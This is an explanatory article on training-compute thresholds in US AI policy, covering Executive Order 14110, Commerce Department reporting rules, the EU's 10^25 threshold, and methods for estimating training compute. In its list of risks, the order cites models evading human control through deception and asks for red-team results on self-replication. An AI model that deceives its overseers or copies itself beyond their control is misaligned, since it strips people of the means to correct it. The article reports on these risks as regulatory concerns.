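# Compute thresholds in US federal AI policy and in state frontier-model laws

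## What a training-compute threshold is and why lawmakers use one

A training-compute threshold is a figure in a law or regulation that singles out artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as notifying a government or reporting the results of safety tests. In the United States the usual figure is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Executive Order 14110 introduced it to federal policy in October 2023. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and later state laws also used it, even though President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its figure at a tenth of that, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

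### What the number counts

The AI models these laws cover consist of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets the values of these parameters. A computer feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. A shorter stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original run.

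Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An operation is one such arithmetic step on integers or on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store fractions and very large or small values. A floating-point operation is usually abbreviated as FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations in the whole training process.

That total is easy to confuse with the machine's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the most developed defence of these thresholds, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year. The 2023 executive order used both measures. It set a threshold of 10^26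 total operations for models and a separate one for computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking. A cluster at that limit would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days if it ran at full speed.

### Two ways of estimating training compute

Developers and outside analysts estimate the total number of operations in a training run from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it.

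The design-based estimate for a language model is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model turns the text so far into a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, this takes two calculations for each layer of the network, one for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the layer before, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter to the forward pass's two.

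Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta reports. That is a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26 and almost four times the European one. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

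The formula omits a term for the length of the passages that the model processes at once. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, includes that term, which adds about 8% to the total for a model with Llama's dimensions and passages of about 8,000 tokens. A larger correction applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the active parameters. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any given token, would take 4.7 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of Llama's total, although the model has more than twice as many parameters, so parameter counts in press coverage are a poor guide to whether a model crosses the threshold.

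The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its advertised peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. Meta reached 41% in the main configuration of its Llama run, with about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips each performing some 400 trillion operations per second. The model card, a summary sheet published with the model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours. Multiplying those hours by the achieved speed gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, some 17% above the design-based figure. Lost time may explain part of the gap, since Meta logged 466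 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and chip-hours wasted by crashes would still count towards the total.

A gap of that size is normal. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, compared the two methods on 23 models in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they recommend making developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

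For a company with its own logs, errors on this scale matter only when a model is close to the threshold. Outsiders have much less information, because many developers publish neither the token count nor the hardware. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including its estimate for GPT-4, accurate to within a factor of about 31. An estimate that uncertain often cannot show whether a model has passed 10^26.

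Lawmakers must also decide which computing counts toward the total, since no formula settles that. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the pre-training figure, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, and that counting it would require companies to measure again for every new variant of a model. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended the opposite default, which was to count all compute that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters unless an exemption applies. By then, post-training could take a larger share. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is even harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would include the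 stronger model's compute when it supplies detailed training signals during the run, but exclude the compute used to produce a dataset that any other developer could reuse. Two laws with the same 10^26 threshold can therefore cover different models, depending on which computing each law counts.

### Compute as a first filter

The argument for regulating by training compute starts from scaling laws. Researchers have found across many training runs that as training compute grows, a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Meta relied on this when it planned Llama. Its engineers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated to their full budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta estimated from the curves that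 the best size for that budget was 402 billion parameters, and it built a model with 405 billion. It also used the curves, together with data from the older Llama 2 models, to predict the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of reasoning, and the prediction was only slightly too low. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law in training compute also predicted benchmark scores more generally, with low error over a wide range of starting points.

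This is good evidence about one developer scaling up one method, but lawmakers need a measure that compares developers who use different data and methods. Epoch AI finds that performance across such models is less predictable from compute, though still correlated with it. Erben and colleagues add that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and that its correlation with capability has weakened as developers shift effort to post-training and to computing at the time of use.

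Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still support using it, mostly for practical reasons, and timing is an important one. A developer must set the compute budget before the run starts, because the run ties up thousands of chips and a great deal of money, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a given threshold. A regulator who learns of it then can ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

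Compute is also hard to game. A company can tune a model to score lower or higher on a particular benchmark, but if it cuts training compute while keeping the same methods, it gets a weaker model, which a cautious regulator would want anyway. Better methods do lower the compute needed for a given ability over time. Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary technical progress and a reason to revise the threshold. That is fair as a description of companies' intent, but whatever the intent, a fixed threshold in a statute will miss more capable models as methods improve.

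A compute threshold also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. Their estimates assume H100 chips at a rather optimistic $1.80 an hour and exclude salaries and earlier experiments. A university laboratory or small start-up is therefore unlikely to cross the 10^26 threshold by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours 10^26 because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. But a fixed threshold excludes fewer developers over time. The computing that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spend more.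 At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about nineteen months.

Heim and Koessler's remaining argument, that outsiders can verify compute, is weaker so far. A cloud company could in principle confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all the regimes it reviewed, including the American and European ones, rely on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

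Training compute is inexpensive to measure and known early, but it is a crude proxy for risk, so Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses it should have to tell the government about the model, test it and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the company must keep. Some precautions could apply from the start, and the company could drop them if the model proves harmless. Heim and Koessler note that some existing rules work similarly. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site closely.

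*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which refer to what a model can do, for example in a cyberattack, and from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Regulators ultimately care about risk, but estimates of it are still unreliable. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute is, and the paper favors relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model. However, measuring capability requires a finished or nearly finished model and a good deal of skilled testing. A regulator who wanted to use capability tests alone would still need a cheaper criterion for selecting which of thousands of models to test. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes how little existing rules cover the use of models after training, but still considers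 compute thresholds a useful pre-screen.

### Executive orders, rules, statutes and preemption

A threshold's legal force depends on the instrument that contains it. An executive order is a directive from the president to the executive branch. It can reach private companies only through powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and a successor can revoke it with a signature. An agency rule is a regulation that a federal department issues under authority from Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The proposal has no force until the department makes it final. Orders often lead to rules; Executive Order 14110, for example, directed the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions for reporting. A federal statute needs the votes of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds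 vote in each house to override a veto. It stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. A state statute, enacted by a state's legislature and governor, applies within that state's jurisdiction, which can include companies based elsewhere that do business there.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute, or courts can infer preemption. Preemption can bar states from a subject altogether, or it can displace only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing, which is called floor preemption. A final agency rule can also preempt state law if it stays within the authority Congress gave the agency. An executive order ordinarily cannot, unless it exercises a power that Congress has delegated. If a president announces a "federal standard"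 for AI by order alone, a state's 10^26 threshold therefore stays in force, but an Act of Congress with the same content could void it.

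## Executive Order 14110: the first federal threshold, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. Most of the order instructs federal agencies on matters such as hiring AI specialists, protecting critical infrastructure and labelling AI-generated images. The compute threshold appears in section 4.2, which covers reports from AI companies to the federal government. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, calls it the "first living example" of a compute threshold.

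### A definition based on capability

Section 3(k) defined the dual-use foundation model. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text without human labels. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception.

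A model belonged to the category even if it had safeguards. For example, a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted if the chatbot built on it refused to discuss nerve agents.

The deciding condition in section 3(k) is a loose capability threshold, since the order specified no test or score. The section does not mention training compute. A developer could not apply the capability condition to a model that did not exist yet, so section 4.2(a) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" *potential* dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) provisionally used compute to determine which models those were.

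### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from these companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on preparing industry for war and emergencies. Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
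- who owned and possessed the model weights, which are the trained parameters, and how the company secured them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for the red-team tests. Before then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: easier access to biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

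A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Heim and Koessler point out that the order required neither red-teaming nor security measures, although a company that reported having done nothing would look irresponsible to the regulator. Section 4.2 also did not let the government delay or forbid a release. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in an NPR interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2023) that companies "can't grade their own homework". Under section 4.2, companies still evaluated their own models, but they had to report the results to the government.

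The order also required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not anyone was training a model on it.

### The interim triggers

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model or cluster reportable, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those conditions regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

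- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines.

The order defined the models of concern by what they could do and used 10^26 as a temporary threshold for deciding who had to report. Commerce could have substituted a different number, or a different kind of condition, without any change to the order, and it proposed its own rules in 2024. The threshold in section 4.2(b) governed only the reports under section 4.2(a), although CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that it applied to all the order's safety provisions, including NIST's work on red-teaming. NIST's guidelines, and a consultation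 on models whose weights are freely available, relied on the capability definition alone.

The order left several questions open. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that it does not specify whether fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 20% of that amount for post-training, the share that DeepSeek used for R1. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, which crosses the reporting threshold only if post-training counts. The order also defines an operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment", meaning the storing of a value. Read literally, that could include steps that the usual formula for training compute leaves out.

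The relation between the definition and the triggers is also unclear. This hardly matters for general-purpose models. A model with only 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over a hundred times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, so any realistic model above the threshold would be far larger than the definition requires. But a biological model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations with about 1.7 trillion tokens, and a smaller one could do so with more data. Such a model would meet the compute trigger, which covers "any model", but have fewer parameters than section 3(k) requires.

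Section 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 threshold. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. This provision relied on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. In the interim, it covered only models that required more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster of the size described above. An equally large model trained on a smaller cluster would not have had to be reported.

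### The lower threshold for biological models

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn patterns in them much as a language model learns patterns in text. The order set the threshold for such models at a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that one model appeared to exceed the biological threshold, while no publicly known model exceeded the general one.

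Using a thousandth of the compute also costs roughly a thousandth as much. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), a short analysis by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumes H100 chips at $2 an hour running at 40% of peak speed. At those rates, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The argument that a compute threshold spares small organisations is therefore weak at 10^23, though it is fairly strong at 10^26.

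Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology. Researchers had published little on scaling laws for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and data quality matters much more to such tools than to general-purpose models. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold more plausible for language models focused on biology, though the evidence there was also limited.

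The type of training data also limits what the biological threshold covers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A tool for designing molecules does not necessarily train on biological sequences, so even a very low biological threshold could miss it.

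### The cluster threshold in chips and days

Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At the 40% utilisation that Clark assumes, it would take about 29 days, so the threshold covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

The number of chips required depends on the numerical format, which the order does not specify. Chips perform more operations per second when they store each number in fewer bits. The table uses Clark's peak speeds, except for the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit figure. That 16-bit speed is consistent with the speed and utilisation Meta reported for Llama.

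| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,300 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | about 990 trillion | about 101,000 |
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 312 trillion | about 320,500 |

Sparsity lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Clark notes that it is generally irrelevant to training, and the order refers to maximum capacity "for training AI", so 50,500 H100s is probably the best reading. But an owner of 60,000 H100s would be over the threshold at 8-bit precision and well under it at 16-bit.

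Either way, the threshold for clusters was high for the time. The roughly 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 had about a sixth of the required capacity at 16-bit precision. At the speed Meta achieved, they would have needed around 180 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer willing to train for that long could therefore have crossed the reporting threshold for models using a cluster too small to be reported.

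Journalists often confused the two measures. CIO Dive gave the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed of the cluster in section 4.2(b). ABC News' September 2024 article *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* made the same mistake, but the copy on the website of Tulane University's Murphy Institute has the correct unit.

### Where 10^26 came from

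The order does not explain the figure. The best evidence of its purpose comes from a senior administration official, who told reporters when Biden signed the order that the threshold would not cover any system then on the market and was "primarily forward-looking", according to CIO Dive. The White House wanted a threshold just above the existing models, so that the next generation would cross it.

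The obvious reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. OpenAI never published its training compute, but Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* reported a rumoured figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a model would reach the threshold within twelve to fourteen months of matching GPT-4. This timing is rough because outside estimates of GPT-4's compute are uncertain. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler had found no model whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^26 operations.

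There is a reasonable argument for putting the threshold there, because companies and researchers had already spent months testing GPT-4 and its rivals, while a model trained with several times more compute might have abilities that nobody had predicted. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator who chose 10^26 at that time should have believed that no existing model had worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise recommends a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute people expected GPT-5 to use, with tests for dangerous capabilities in every model that crossed it.

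*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites other proposals that, like the White House's, set thresholds of about this size. They would regulate models larger than any already deployed, starting at 10^26 or 10^27. All of this supports a threshold somewhere above GPT-4, but it does not show that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. The choice of a round power of ten suggests that nobody claimed such precision.

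### The European Union's 10^25

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set a lower threshold of 10^25, which covered models already in use. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported training compute above that level, and analysts estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 had also passed it. Heim and Koessler read the Act as aiming at models at and above the frontier, while the American order aimed only at models above it.

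The difference in cost affects how many companies each threshold covers. Clark's chip costs nearly match those of Heim and Koessler, but he multiplies them by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs. This gives $10.4 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $104 million for one of 10^26. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run by March 2024, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark had an interest in the question because Anthropic is subject to such rules, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

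The thresholds also have different legal effects. In Europe, the developer of a model above 10^25 must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model does not pose one, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The American order's interim thresholds allowed neither exception. Developers had to report a model over 10^26 even if it was harmless, and did not have to report a dangerous general-purpose model under 10^26 unless Commerce changed the conditions. However, a mistake burdened a developer less under the American order, because the order only required reporting.

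Finally, the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the order also counted integer operations. Under a recital to the Act, an explanatory passage that guides its interpretation, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The European total for a model can therefore be higher than the American one if the American figure covers only pre-training.

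### Objections and replies

The order's use of the Defense Production Act was its most legally vulnerable part. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could secure military supplies, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that using it to oversee AI developers was new. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that the order stretched the Act beyond its text and history. Presidents had used it to prioritise defence contracts, stockpile minerals, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reports on AI training did not increase the supply of anything. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also called the order an overreach and urged Congress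 to re-examine the Act.

The main reply is that the order used a mild part of the law. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes Title I of the Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise orders, from Title VII, which includes a power to gather information. Biden used Title VII. Mehra accepts that this title could plausibly support the reporting duty, since it lets the president require reports and inspect records. But the information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, or must serve studies of industry. To meet this condition, the order presented the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and critical infrastructure. Congress had added critical infrastructure to the Act's definition of national defence after the attacks of September 2001. The dispute is therefore about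 whether the safety of a commercial AI model is a matter of defence supply. That is easier to argue for a model that could help attack a power grid than for AI in general, and Mehra doubted that the order would survive in court.

Others thought the order was too weak. CIO Dive noted that the order set no consequences for companies that failed to comply, and quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester who wanted mandatory requirements instead of more voluntary frameworks. White House officials told NPR that stronger enforcement would require legislation from Congress.

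Complaints about the burden came mainly from investors. ABC News reported that Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and said regulators wrongly assumed that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. His firm also feared that regulation would stifle AI start-ups. The objection to limits exaggerated section 4.2, because the order set no limit on training. Few start-ups would have come near the general threshold, since a training run of that size would have cost about $100 million. Horowitz's point about the number of companies is stronger over the long run, because falling chip prices bring more developers above any fixed threshold.

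Horowitz also asked what would happen if a model of that size were needed to cure cancer. Under the order, its developer would have had to file reports about it. The question is a stronger objection to legislation that imposes heavier duties at the same threshold, such as the bill California's legislature passed in 2024.

Scientists who called the number arbitrary had a more serious case. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that risk depends on the training data, where and how people use a model, and safety work after training. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told ABC News that the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more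 with smaller models and widely used products could do harm without coming near the threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misdescribes how the regulations use compute. The order required the developer of a model above 10^26 operations to give the government information to judge whether the model was dangerous, rather than presuming that it was. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, conceded to ABC News that the thresholds might not capture exactly the right models, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

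That reply works better for models above the threshold than for models below it. A harmless model that crossed 10^26 only meant some paperwork for its developer, but the government might never hear of a dangerous model that stayed below. To address this, the order instructed Commerce to keep the conditions up to date, so a great deal depended on Commerce doing so. It was also uncertain whether updates should raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and evidence that large models are safe are reasons to raise it.

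### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Commerce had proposed a rule on the reporting duty four months earlier but had not finalized it, so the duty still depended on Biden's order and its interim thresholds. The revocation ended the Secretary of Commerce's instruction to require the reports, and 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20 no longer determined who had to file them.

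Revoking the order did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. A few days later, Trump therefore signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* called the fate of Commerce's proposed rules uncertain.

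The Defense Production Act was unaffected, and Biden's use of it remains a precedent. In a commentary on a later dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic, the Institute for Law & AI says the 2023 order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The company could still argue that a power to request information does not justify compelling it to do more.

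## Commerce Department rules built on the threshold, 2024 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 left the Commerce Department to turn its interim thresholds into regulations. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, issued two proposals and one rule that took effect. The first proposal gave no numerical threshold, the second adopted 10^26 operations, and the rule used 10^26 as a minimum that could rise.

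### Foreign customers of cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It concerned companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. A January 2021 executive order had directed Commerce to make these companies verify foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement for the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in such attacks.

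Under the proposal, each provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would then verify the identity of the customer and of anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. A provider with a good anti-abuse programme could be exempted from these checks, but it would still have to report AI training.

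A reportable model had to meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also had to have capabilities that could aid or automate part of a malicious operation, such as finding software vulnerabilities, selecting targets or spreading disinformation.

The definition set no compute threshold. Commerce would publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules, and BIS mentioned pre-training compute only as one condition that those rules might include. The proposed regulation omitted the interim conditions in Executive Order 14110, which were 10^26 operations on a large cluster. Leaving the conditions to interpretive rules gave Commerce flexibility, because an agency can normally issue such rules without first inviting comments. But cloud providers would need a compute threshold to know when to report, because they can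 estimate how much computing a customer has used but usually cannot see what the customer's model can do.

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could result in the training of such a model. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security practices protecting the weights. A transaction could also become reportable after it began. In one of BIS's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company and does not expect the model to meet the conditions, but learns during training that it will.

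Unlike Executive Order 14110, the proposal specified penalties. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, which would make the second figure $140 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

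Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* but asked BIS to delay requiring reports on AI training until allied countries had adopted matching rules. Their condition makes sense if customers can easily switch to a provider abroad. Some companies had raised that concern in 2021, when Commerce first consulted on the identity checks and on its power to restrict foreign accounts.

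BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an online database of federal documents, lists no final rule for it, although that is weak evidence on its own. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI reports. The identity checks are based on the separate 2021 order, so Commerce could still finish that half of the rule, which would not need a compute threshold.

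### Quarterly reports on large models and clusters

BIS began collecting information about American developers before it had a regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Executive Order 14110, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 11 September, proposed following this survey with regular reports. BIS took comments on the proposal for a month.

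The duty would apply to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and non-profit research centres were not exempt. They would all have to notify BIS if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run for any AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
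- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, without sparsity, and with networking above 300 gigabits per second.

BIS left the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to a separate survey.

The BIS proposal kept the order's 10^26 figure but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so linked sites could count as one cluster if the connections between them were fast enough. The order had left open whether to count speed gains from sparsity. The proposal excluded them, so a cluster would need about 50,500 Nvidia H100 chips at 8-bit precision to cross the cluster threshold. But it still did not name a numerical format, so an owner could argue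 for using the chips' slower 16-bit speed.

The proposal was clearer than the order about how to count operations. Chips do most of their training work in a combined step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. BIS specified that each such step counts as two operations, which matches the standard formula for training compute. A developer who counted each step once would report a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 0.95 × 10^26, just under the threshold.

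BIS also defined training to include fine-tuning, but the reporting trigger was a "training run", and the text did not specify whether pre-training and later fine-tuning count as one run or two. If they count as two, a developer could pass 10^26 operations in total without having to report.

Notifications would be due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each would have to cover plans for the six months after its due date. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the subjects listed in the order, including training plans, the protection of weights and red-team results, along with other information about safety or national security. A developer with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

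With six months' notice, the government could have learned of a large run well before it began. But Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know only a few weeks beforehand that a run will cross a threshold. Many early notices would therefore have contained plans that later changed. The proposal, like the order, required no safety tests and gave BIS no power to stop a release.

Much of the document explains why these reports belong under the Defense Production Act, which is the order's weakest legal point. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many American companies could supply such models, and whether the models were reliable enough for military products and secure against sabotage. This argument fits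 the Act's power to collect information for industry studies better than a general concern about AI safety does. It is less convincing for the questions about self-replication, which BIS justified by saying that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models.

The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if all 15 had to report. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced, but noted that updates to the technical conditions might limit the increase, which suggests it was considering higher thresholds.

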